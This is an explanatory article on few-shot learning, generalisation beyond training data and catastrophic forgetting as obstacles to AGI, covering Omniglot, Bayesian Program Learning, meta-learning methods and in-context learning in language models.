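# Few-shot learning, strong generalisation and catastrophic forgetting as obstacles to artificial general intelligence

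## Three obstacles and the argument behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose intelligence would be as broad as a person's, though the exact definition is disputed. Most current attempts to build one rely on deep learning, a family of methods in which a neural network with many layers learns a task from data. Deep learning came to dominate much of AI after it sharply improved image recognition in 2012, and critics soon argued that it could not lead to general intelligence by itself.

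Three lasting complaints about neural networks concern problems that follow from the way they learn. Networks need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing, they do badly when conditions differ from those of their training, and they tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and passes them through layers of small units that combine and transform them into an answer. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too.

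Suppose the task is to read handwritten digits. The standard collection for this, MNIST, has 60,000 training images, about 6,000 for each digit. Training goes as follows:

1. The network takes in a small batch of images and gives, for each one, a probability for every digit from 0 to 9.
2. A formula called the loss turns its mistakes into one number, which is high when the network gave the right digit a low probability.
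3. A procedure called backpropagation calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. Together these slopes form the gradient.
4. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, w becomes w − η·(∂L/∂w), where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.
5. The next batch comes in, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

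This procedure is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the latest examples and includes no description of what a digit is.

### The assumption of a single source

A low loss on the training images proves little, because a network could in principle memorise them. The aim is a low loss on images it has never seen. Statistical theory supports that hope on one assumption: training and test examples come from the same source, as if someone had shuffled one large pile of examples and dealt it into two. Training lowers the average loss over n examples,

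(1/n) · [L(example 1) + … + L(example n)],

while users care about the average loss over everything the source could produce. When n is large and the examples are random draws from that source, the training average is usually a good guide to the one users care about. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, gave the practical version: a network generalises well when it has a great deal of data and the test data resemble it, so that new answers fall in between old ones.

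A few examples give little guidance on how to set a network's weights. Countless settings will fit three pictures of an unfamiliar letter but classify a fourth differently. Choosing between them requires prior knowledge of what letters are like, and a network with random weights has almost none, which is why it needs so much data.

The assumption also fails when test examples come from a different distribution than the training examples. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, showed this in 1997 with a very small experiment. He trained networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but they failed on odd numbers, giving 14 for 15, for instance. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last output unit had never been on during training. The rules "copy the input" and "copy the input,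 but end with 0" fit the training data equally well, although a person would choose the first.

Forgetting occurs when the examples arrive one task after another instead of shuffled together. Consider a model with only two weights, a and b. In task 1 the model's output is a + b and the correct answer is 1. In task 2 the output is a alone and the correct answer is 0. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 solves both. If both weights start at zero and gradient descent trains on task 1 alone, it raises them equally and stops at a = b = 0.5. Training on task 2 then lowers a to 0 but leaves b at 0.5, because task 2 doesn't use b. The model now solves task 2, but its output on task 1 has fallen from 1 to 0.5. If the examples had been shuffled, training on task 1 would have kept correcting the errors introduced by task 2, and the weights would have settled at a = 0, b = 1. In real networks many skills share the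 same weights, and the damage can be much worse. Researchers first measured it in small networks at the end of the 1980s.

### The critics' case in 2017 and 2018

Much of the case against deep learning at the time came from cognitive science. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared human learners with the deep Q-network (DQN), a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory. DQN learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score, and reached human level or better on 29 of them.

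DQN did badly at Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. It trained on about 924 hours of play and scored less than 10% of the total of a professional gamer who had trained for about two hours. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the gamer's score but still learned slowly. After two hours of play, the 83% version scored below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of the paper's authors watched an expert play on YouTube for two minutes, then matched or beat the professional's score within 20 minutes of practice.

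Lake and colleagues also argued that what DQN had learned was rigid. Changing the colour of the objects or giving it a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, would ruin its play unless it was retrained. People adapt to either change with little or no practice.

One can object that the comparison is unfair, because the gamer comes to Frostbite with years of experience of objects, animals and other games, while DQN starts with random weights. Lake and colleagues accepted this and built their argument on it. They argued that people never start from scratch, so a machine that learns like a person needs a similarly rich starting point. They wanted it to include an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and concepts made of parts that can recombine. For their purposes, they left open whether engineers should build these in or let the machine learn them. Some researchers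 hoped that enough data and computing power would be sufficient without any special design. Lake and colleagues thought that hope worth exploring but were not sure it was realistic.

Marcus's paper lists ten limits of deep learning, and the need for data comes first. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 but under 21 knows at once whether he or she has one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition. Poor transfer is next on the list. A successor to DQN failed at the Atari game Breakout when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. In a reading test, Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into the passages, and average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus also complained that deep learning presumes a stable world.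 Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, worked well at first and then missed the peak of the 2013 season.

He traced many of these failures to an inability to generalise beyond the space of the training examples. He proposed combining deep learning with programs that manipulate symbols.

Forgetting is not among the ten. DQN did not face it between games, because a new network was trained for each one. Within a game, DQN used a technique called replay, storing past frames and training on each about eight more times. This partly restores the shuffling of the training data.

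### How language models changed the terms

These judgments were about systems that mostly learned one task from random weights. The language models that lead the field in late 2026 have already been trained on large amounts of text when they start a new task.

Their training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. A token is a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Gradient descent works as before, and the loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and the training set can be enormous.

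Post-training covers everything after that. Developers fine-tune the model by continuing gradient descent on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Since 2024, laboratories have used this method to train reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. After release, the model's weights normally stay fixed.

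Pretraining supplies much of the rich starting point that Lake and colleagues wanted, although they doubted this approach. Through in-context learning, a released model can also learn a task from a definition or a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. It could therefore learn a made-up word like "schmister" from its definition.

The single-source assumption persists, however. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, described an early case of two-stage training. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned first from a database of 65,000 games and then by reinforcement learning against itself. It beat leading players, yet at first it could not adapt to maps outside the set it knew, a change that even weak human players handle easily. As late as January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a puzzle-solving competition, attributed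 the reasoning performance of frontier models largely to how much of the relevant knowledge their training had covered. Moreover, post-training follows pretraining and usually uses different data, the conditions under which networks forget.

### How far generalisation reaches

Success on new examples can mean very different things. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separated three levels:

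- Local generalisation handles new examples from a known source, for a task with plenty of training data. A classifier that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen, of the same size and kind as its training photographs, does this.
- Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks and settings without further human help, including situations that the developers could not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
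- Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. In 2019 the only examples were humans and possibly some other animals.

In the cases that follow, strong generalisation means the broad and extreme levels. Chollet counts handling expected disturbances as local generalisation, so the boundary depends on what developers prepared for. If a classifier fails in fog and its developers add foggy photographs to the training set, a good score in fog afterwards is evidence of local generalisation only.

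Chollet judged the deep networks of 2019 to be local generalisers, however high their scores. He argued that developers with unlimited data can train a system to any level of skill at a task without improving its ability to generalise. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to win.

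### Two meanings of AGI

How much these obstacles matter depends on how AGI is defined. Some definitions are based on what a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100% on a battery of human cognitive tests.

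Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the home page of the tests that grew out of his paper, accordingly defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Suppose two systems with the same starting knowledge become equally good at a job, one after two hours of practice and the other after 924. The faster learner would be far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, but OpenAI's definition would not distinguish between them.

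If AGI is a stock of skills, a company can use money to get around the obstacles. It can buy more data, train on the conditions it expects, and retrain on old and new examples together so that the system keeps its old skills. The resulting system may be expensive, but it still counts as AGI. If AGI is efficient learning instead, extra data and having to relearn old skills both make the system less efficient, and training on the expected conditions removes the novelty from the test.

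In practice the two meanings overlap. The battery in *A Definition of AGI* includes long-term memory storage, the capability to continually learn new information, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) lists scores of zero on it for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme of 2023, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it, counts learning new skills among the tasks of a general system. Even so, the choice of definition can determine whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The paper checked this claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and found that only a definition based on performance supported it.

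Chollet's definition leaves a hard question about whether a language model's pretraining counts as prior knowledge, the counterpart of evolution and childhood, or as practice. A model that learns a task from three examples in a prompt looks as quick as a person if its pretraining is prior knowledge, but it is an extremely slow learner if all that text counts as practice.

The first three of the nine cases concern learning from little data, the next three concern conditions and tasks unlike those in training, and the last three concern keeping old skills while learning new ones.

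## Recognising a new character from one example

Handwritten characters allow a fairer comparison between people and machines than Atari games do. Characters from an unfamiliar alphabet are new to both, and an experimenter can give each exactly one example. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) presents a test based on this idea and a program that performed as well as people on it. The neural networks in the comparison made roughly two to eight times as many mistakes as people.

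The Omniglot dataset holds 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Some of the alphabets, such as Greek and Korean, are in everyday use, and others are historical or invented, like the alien script in the television series *Futurama*. Each alphabet has between 14 and 55 characters, according to *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (2019). Twenty online workers copied each printed character with a mouse or trackpad, and Omniglot stores the cursor's movement as well as the finished picture. It has far more characters than MNIST and far fewer drawings of each.

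Thirty of the alphabets, with 964 characters, form a background set. A learner may study these beforehand to find out what characters are like in general. The test characters all come from the other twenty alphabets.

### The 20-way one-shot test

Each trial shows one drawing of a new character and a grid of 20 different characters from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. The learner has to pick the character in the grid that matches the new one. Random guessing is wrong 95% of the time. The full test has ten alphabets with 40 trials each.

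People chose wrongly in 4.5% of trials and the program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), in 3.3%. Forty people answered ten trials each, so these rates amount to about 18 and 13 mistakes in 400 trials, a difference too small to rank the program above people. The participants also worked quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so careful people would probably do better.

The main neural comparison was a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. It learned to sort the background drawings into their 964 classes, so it had no output for a new character. Lake and colleagues instead used the activity of its last hidden layer, a list of 3,000 numbers, to describe each drawing, and picked the drawing with the most similar description. The error rate was 13.5%. A Siamese network, which learns from pairs of drawings whether they show the same character, had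 an error rate of 8.0%, helped by extra training drawings made by distorting the originals. A third deep-learning model had an error rate of 34.8%, not much better than the 38.8% of a simple method that compares the shapes of the ink directly.

### How Bayesian Program Learning draws a character

BPL treats a character as a small program for drawing it. It can invent a new character in four steps:

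1. It chooses the number of strokes, κ, following the frequencies in the background alphabets.
2. It builds each stroke S from a library of 1,250 short pen movements learned from the background drawings. Each movement makes some successors more likely than others.
3. It chooses a relation R that places each stroke. A stroke can start at the beginning of an earlier one, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of the others. About half start along an earlier stroke.
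4. To make a particular drawing, it adds some wobble to the strokes, shifts and rescales the whole, and lays ink along the path.

The first three steps define the character itself, ψ, whose probability is a product:

P(ψ) = P(κ) · P(S₁)P(R₁) · P(S₂)P(R₂ | S₁) · … , with one pair of factors for every stroke.

To recognise a character, BPL works backwards from the image to the programs that could have produced it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a program given an image is proportional to P(image | program) · P(program). For example, a plus sign could be two crossing lines or four short lines that meet in the middle. Both programs reproduce the picture, so their prior probabilities, learned from real handwriting, help to decide between them. There are too many possible programs to check them all, so BPL thins the ink to a skeleton, traces plausible pen routes through it, and keeps the five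 best programs. To compare a second drawing, it adjusts those programs slightly to fit and calculates how probable the second drawing is, given the first. It then selects the candidate with the highest score.

BPL needs only one example of a new character because it has already learned from other alphabets how much a stroke varies from one writer to the next. The example only has to show which strokes make up the character and how they join.

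Lake and colleagues tested this by altering the program. When they let strokes vary three times as much as in real handwriting, the error rate rose to 11.0%. When they removed the division into parts, treating every character as one long curve, it rose to 14.0%. Removing the learned preferences for particular strokes and relations hardly affected recognition, and the error rate was 3.5%. BPL also needed little background training. With two different sets of only five alphabets to study, its error rates were 4.3% and 4.0%, while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0% and 22.3%.

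Recognition was one of five tasks. The others were drawing new examples of a character, parsing it into strokes, inventing characters in the style of a given alphabet, and inventing characters freely. For these four, human judges compared work by people and by BPL and tried to identify the machine's, so a score of 50% means they could not tell the two apart. The judges scored 52% on new examples, 49% on characters in a given style and 51% on free invention. BPL was least convincing at parsing, where judges who watched films of the strokes being drawn scored 59%.

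A defender of neural networks can object that BPL's success owes much to its designers. They built in the knowledge that characters are drawn with pens and trained it on recorded pen movements, while the networks were trained only on images. BPL would not work on photographs of dogs. But the result showed that one example can be enough for a machine with the right prior knowledge, and it left open whether a network could acquire that knowledge by training.

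### Meta-learning: training on the act of learning

Deep learning researchers approached this problem with meta-learning, or learning to learn, which trains a network on a long series of small learning problems called episodes. An episode might contain one labelled drawing of each of 20 background characters, and further drawings of the same characters to classify. The loss measures mistakes on the further drawings, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it. The next episode uses other characters, so memorising any one of them helps little, but a good way of using the labelled examples helps in every episode.

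Whole tasks now serve as the training examples, as single images do in ordinary training. The single-source assumption therefore applies to tasks, so new tasks must resemble the training tasks. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) warned in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* that their method would stop working if new tasks differed too much from the training tasks.

Their matching network turns each drawing into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it as a point in a space. It then compares the new drawing x with each labelled drawing xᵢ and lets them vote:

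prediction = a(x, x₁)·y₁ + … + a(x, xₖ)·yₖ.

Here yᵢ is the label of example i, and a(x, xᵢ) is the weight of its vote, which grows with the similarity between the embeddings of x and xᵢ. The weights of all the votes add up to 1. The network can recognise a new character without any change to its parameters, just as language models can learn in context without changing theirs. On a 20-way one-shot test the network was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for a Siamese network and 69.5% for the features of an ordinary classifier.

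Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, simplified the idea. A prototypical network averages the embeddings of each class's examples and assigns a new drawing to the nearest average, or prototype. If d is the squared distance from the drawing to prototype c, then

P(class k) = exp(−d(x, cₖ)) / [exp(−d(x, c₁)) + exp(−d(x, c₂)) + …].

Suppose an embedding has two numbers (the real one has 64) and there are two drawings of each of two characters:

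- Character A's drawings lie at (1, 0) and (1, 4), so its prototype is (1, 2).
- Character B's drawings lie at (3, 2) and (5, 2), so its prototype is (4, 2).
- A new drawing lands at (2, 2). Its squared distance is 1 from A's prototype and 4 from B's.
- The probability of A is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴) = 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.018), or about 95%.

The closest single drawing is one of B's, at (3, 2), but averaging keeps one unusual drawing from determining the classification. If the right answer is A, the loss is −ln 0.95, about 0.05, and training adjusts the embedding to reduce it further. With one example per class, the prototype is that example, and the method differs from a matching network only in how it measures distance. Snell and colleagues reached 96.0% accuracy on the 20-way one-shot test.

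Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) does change the weights for each new task. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looked for starting weights from which a step or two of gradient descent on a few examples would be enough. Let θ be the starting weights and Lᵢ the loss on task i. The inner update practises on the few labelled examples of that task:

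θᵢ′ = θ − α·∇Lᵢ(θ),

where ∇ stands for the gradient and α is the size of the step. The network then faces fresh examples of the same task. The outer update adds up the losses after practice over several tasks and changes the starting weights:

θ ← θ − β·∇[L₁(θ₁′) + L₂(θ₂′) + …].

The outer gradient is with respect to the starting weights θ, although the network makes its errors with the adapted weights θᵢ′. Starting weights that perform badly can therefore still be good if they improve quickly.

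Finn and colleagues illustrated this with sine waves of varying height and position. After meta-training, a network could adapt to a new wave from five points and fill in half of the curve where it had no points. A network trained on the same waves in the ordinary way could not, because different waves have different values at the same input. MAML reached 95.8% accuracy on Omniglot. The method also works for reinforcement learning, and researchers later applied meta-learning to combinations of words.

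### What was solved by 2019

Accuracies of 94 to 96%, though close to the human result, come from an easier test. Vinyals and colleagues mixed characters from different alphabets in the same trial, and these are easier to tell apart than 20 characters from one alphabet. They also trained on more characters, and quadrupled the number by counting each character turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as a new one. Snell and colleagues and Finn and colleagues followed the same procedure.

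In *The Omniglot challenge*, a report on three years of progress, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) listed the results by condition and retrained a prototypical network on the original task. The table gives error rates for one-shot classification among 20 characters.

| Method | Original test, 30 background alphabets | Original test, 5 background alphabets | Same alphabet, with rotated characters in training | Mixed alphabets, with rotated characters in training |
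|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% or less | – | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – | – |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | – | – |
| Siamese network | – | – | 8.0% | – |
| Matching network | – | – | – | 6.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| MAML | – | – | – | 4.2% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | – | – | – |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% | 2.5% |

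The same prototypical method's error rate rises from 4.0% to 13.7% on the original test, and to 30.1% when it is trained on only five alphabets. The best network under the original conditions, the recursive cortical network, builds shapes explicitly out of parts. Only the attentive recurrent comparator, which compares two images through a series of glimpses, made fewer errors than people on characters from a single alphabet, and it needed rotated characters and randomly distorted drawings in training.

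Whether this counts as a solution depends on how much background a fair test should allow. Lake and colleagues argued that most people know one or a few alphabets, so 30 is already generous. They accepted distorted drawings as a rough stand-in for what human vision already does, but found the added characters harder to justify. But a person who knows one alphabet also brings years of other experience to the test, as the Frostbite player did, while a network that starts with random weights has only the alphabets.

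There had been less progress on the other four tasks. Several networks could draw new examples of a character, but the drawings tended to have poorly formed strokes and to vary too much or too little. Nobody had tested these drawings on human judges, and Lake and colleagues doubted that they would pass. Lake and colleagues also reported no network results for parsing characters into strokes. When networks generated new characters in the style of an alphabet, the results were often blurred. Generating new characters without a set style seemed achievable. No new system had attempted all five tasks together, as the challenge required.

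Researchers kept improving on the easier test, standard Omniglot classification, until it stopped being informative. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) reports that recent methods were almost perfect on it and introduces a harder replacement made from printed characters. The original version remained difficult for longer. According to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), the challenge's creators still regarded it as unsolved for networks that do not rely on heavy augmentation of the training data.

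*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) presents a later model that gets no background training on other alphabets before it sees its one example. Judges were close to chance at telling its drawings from people's, though its classification was good but not excellent. Its designers' choice of how it represents a shape is a kind of prior knowledge, but the model needs much less prior knowledge than Lake and colleagues had thought necessary.

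### Good features and a simple classifier

The table also shows that meta-learning did not always help. On the original test, a prototypical network trained on episodes had an error rate of 13.7%, against 13.5% for a plain convolutional network trained to name the background characters. With five alphabets, the prototypical network did worse than the plain one.

Similar results soon appeared for photographs. The usual test is miniImageNet, which has 100 classes of small pictures; the task is to tell five new classes apart. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to classify pictures from 64 classes in the ordinary way. They then froze it, removed its last layer, and used the rest to turn pictures into features. For each new task they fitted only a linear classifier, which adds up the features using a separate set of weights for each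 class.

This method was right 62.0% of the time with one example per class and 79.6% with five. MetaOptNet, a leading meta-learning method with the same kind of network, scored 62.6% and 78.6%. Tian and colleagues then trained a second copy of their network to imitate the first one's outputs, which raised the scores to 64.8% and 82.1%. MAML and prototypical networks had scored about 49% with one example, but they used much smaller networks, so their scores are weaker evidence about the methods themselves.

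Network size may also explain why ordinary features did so badly in the experiments of Vinyals and colleagues. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019) found that a simple baseline became competitive with meta-learning once the network was deeper. When the new classes came from a different kind of image than the training classes, the baseline compared favourably with every meta-learning method tested. If training on episodes taught a general skill of learning, one would expect it to help most in this case.

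Few-shot learning therefore seems to be fast mainly because of the features the network has already learned, and much less because of a special learning procedure. Learning those features is the slow part. Tian and colleagues' network saw 600 pictures of each of its 64 training classes before it learned a new class from a single picture.

### Remembering a picture after one look

Matching networks and frozen features also both keep the new example outside the network, as a stored embedding or in a small separate classifier. Storing new information in the network's own weights is harder. Orhan (2022) compared networks with people on this problem in *Can deep learning match the efficiency of human visual long-term memory*.

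Orhan repeated a 2008 psychology experiment with a neural network, Image GPT. The human participants had seen 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each, then had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. The unfamiliar picture showed a new kind of object, another object of the same kind, or the same object in a different state. Image GPT learns to predict a picture pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text. Orhan trained it on the same 2,500 pictures and, in each trial, took the picture it gave the higher probability as its answer.

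People needed only one look at the pictures. Networks that started from random weights needed dozens of passes through them to do as well, while networks pretrained on over a million photographs, or on video from cameras worn by three young children, needed about ten. After one pass, even the pretrained networks were near chance, with the photograph-trained one scoring about 53%.

A network about a quarter of the size scored 51% after one pass. Orhan calculated that at this rate a network would need about 10¹⁹ weights to match people, more than the number of connections in a human brain. The estimate is very fragile because the gap between the two networks was smaller than the uncertainty in either score. He noted that slightly different assumptions bring the figure down to 10¹³, and that much larger models might improve suddenly. The experiment tested only one type of network. He also pointed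 out that an external memory might solve the problem easily, though it would require more storage and searching.

### Image-and-language models

Current image-and-language models, which accept pictures as well as text in their prompts, have far richer features than any of these networks. No results for such a model on Omniglot itself appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026, but two related tests give some idea of what these models can do.

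Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a version of miniImageNet in which the five classes have made-up names such as "blicket" and "dax". With one labelled picture per class, the model gave the right name 96.5% of the time, and with two it answered all 200 questions correctly. Their software chose example pictures similar to the one being classified, which may have helped a little. The main limitation is that only the names were new. The pictures show ordinary objects and animals, so the model had to attach a word to a category it probably knew already.

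In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) made it uncertain which feature defines a new category. Their models receive one picture that belongs to the category and a few that do not. The first picture might show an animal with an unusual shape, texture and pattern, any of which could define the category. If the other pictures share its texture and pattern, only the shape can define the category, and the model should accept new pictures that have that shape.

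When told that one of these three attributes defined the category, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 90.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra 88.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Both did worst, at about 82%, when the defining attribute was the pattern. The open models tested had at most 38 billion weights. The best of them reached 67%, and many scored close to 50%. Even the two leading models did substantially better when told which kinds of attribute to consider, so part of the difficulty is working out what could define a category.

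Ogata and colleagues also collected photographs of 297 newly described species, which are unlikely to have appeared widely in the models' training data. Telling one of these species from its close relatives remained difficult for the models, and instructions on how to reason through the comparison helped little when the two species belonged to the same genus.

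## Learning from examples in a prompt

A prototypical network can classify a new character from one drawing because its designers trained it on many similar small problems. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token of ordinary text, yet it could pick up many language tasks from a few examples in its prompt, as Brown, Mann and colleagues showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

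After GPT-3, researchers mostly used "few-shot learning" to mean in-context learning. Until then, the usual way to give a language model a new task was to fine-tune it on thousands of labelled examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands.

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as the largest earlier model of the same general design. It trained on 300 billion tokens, 60% of them from filtered pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The rest came from a more selective set of web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia.

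### What the examples added

Brown and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction, one-shot prompts added one worked example, and few-shot prompts added as many examples as would fit within the model's 2,048-token limit, usually between 10 and 100.

Some of the tasks were word puzzles that the model was unlikely to have met in its training text. In one of them, letters from the end of a word have moved to the front. A short prompt for it could look like this:

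```
lyinevitab = inevitably
dengar = garden
stermon = monster
tlecas =
```

GPT-3 continues the text, and the correct continuation is "castle". The prompt in the actual few-shot test had 100 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on this puzzle and four other tasks.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
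| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Restoring a word whose letters have moved round | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The few-shot score on TriviaQA was higher than those of systems fine-tuned for the task, including one that could look up documents. But examples of other trivia questions can't supply the fact needed to answer a new one, so they probably helped by showing what sort of answer to give. The much larger gain on WebQuestions may have a similar cause, since Brown and colleagues suspected that the style of its questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model.

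The word puzzles are better evidence of learning, because GPT-3 could hardly do them from an instruction alone but solved one type two times in three when given 100 examples. It still could not reverse a word. Part of the difficulty is that a token usually covers several letters, so the model has to work out how each token is spelled before it can rearrange the letters.

Larger models also gained more from the same examples than smaller ones. Brown and colleagues described learning from a prompt as meta-learning, with pretraining as the slow outer loop and reading the prompt as the fast inner loop. Reading the prompt changes only the network's activations, whereas the inner loop in MAML updates the model's weights.

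### How fixed weights can learn

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network built around attention. An attention head is a small component that lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions. It computes a weighted sum,

output = a₁·v₁ + a₂·v₂ + … ,

where vᵢ is information from earlier token i, and aᵢ is larger the better that token matches the current one, by a measure of similarity that the network has learned. A matching network votes on labels in much the same way.

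Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified a simple circuit made from two such heads. Suppose a story mentions "Doctor Ferrow", a name the model has never met, and later reaches the word "Doctor" again. If each word is one token, the circuit works as follows:

1. A head in an early layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "Ferrow" now also records that "Doctor" came before it.
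2. At the second "Doctor", a head in a later layer, the induction head, gives most of its attention to positions that record "Doctor" as the token before them. It finds "Ferrow".
3. The induction head copies "Ferrow" towards the output, which makes it the likely next token.

Induction heads follow the rule "if A was followed by B before, predict B after A", which works for any A and B. In larger models, some of these heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical, so they can continue a pattern of translations, not only an exact repetition.

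Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this measure improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models can't form induction heads and showed no abrupt improvement, unless the researchers changed their design so that one layer was enough. Removing the heads from small models eliminated much of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models was weaker, mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appear together.

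Copying doesn't explain how a model could work out a numerical rule from examples. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that attention can reproduce the effect of a training step. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y as w·x. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error gives

w = η·(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …).

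Its prediction for a new x is therefore

w·x = η·[(x₁x)·y₁ + (x₂x)·y₂ + …].

The right-hand side is now a weighted sum of the example answers and no longer contains w, so an attention head can compute it directly from the prompt. If the hidden rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and η is 0.2, the prediction for x = 3 is 0.2·(3·2 + 6·4) = 6, which is correct.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on problems of this kind. A single layer with simplified attention learned to make almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and deeper models behaved like several steps of an improved version. It is much less certain that large language models do this with ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) found that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of the examples, which is evidence against a close equivalence.

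Neither account explains why training on text should produce such circuits. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the training data, using the Omniglot characters. Their transformers read eight characters with their labels and then had to label a ninth. In-context learning appeared when the training data resembled language in that characters came in bursts, as a rare name does in a news story, and belonged to very many classes, most of them rare. It also helped if the same character could have different labels in different sequences. Under these conditions, memorising every label is difficult, but the answer often appears a few items earlier in the sequence.

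Models that learned to use the context often failed to store the labels in their weights, and vice versa. Training on a skewed distribution, with a few very common characters and many rare ones, allowed models to do both. Word frequencies in natural language have roughly this shape. Recurrent networks of similar size, which read a sequence one item at a time and have no attention, did not learn in context from the same data. In-context learning therefore seems to depend on both the network's design and its training data.

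### Does a prompt teach a task or identify one?

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises tasks it learned in pretraining. The answer affects how well its few-shot scores measure its ability to learn.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) gave the recognition view a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In simplified notation,

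P(answer | prompt) = P(answer | task 1, prompt)·P(task 1 | prompt) + P(answer | task 2, prompt)·P(task 2 | prompt) + … ,

where the sum covers every task the model knows from pretraining. Three film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" make it very likely that the task is to judge the reviewer's opinion. The other terms then shrink, and the model does what it could already do.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) supported this view. The researchers replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones. A student could not learn a new task from such examples, but the accuracy of 12 models, including GPT-3, fell only slightly on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format mattered more than pairing each text with its correct label.

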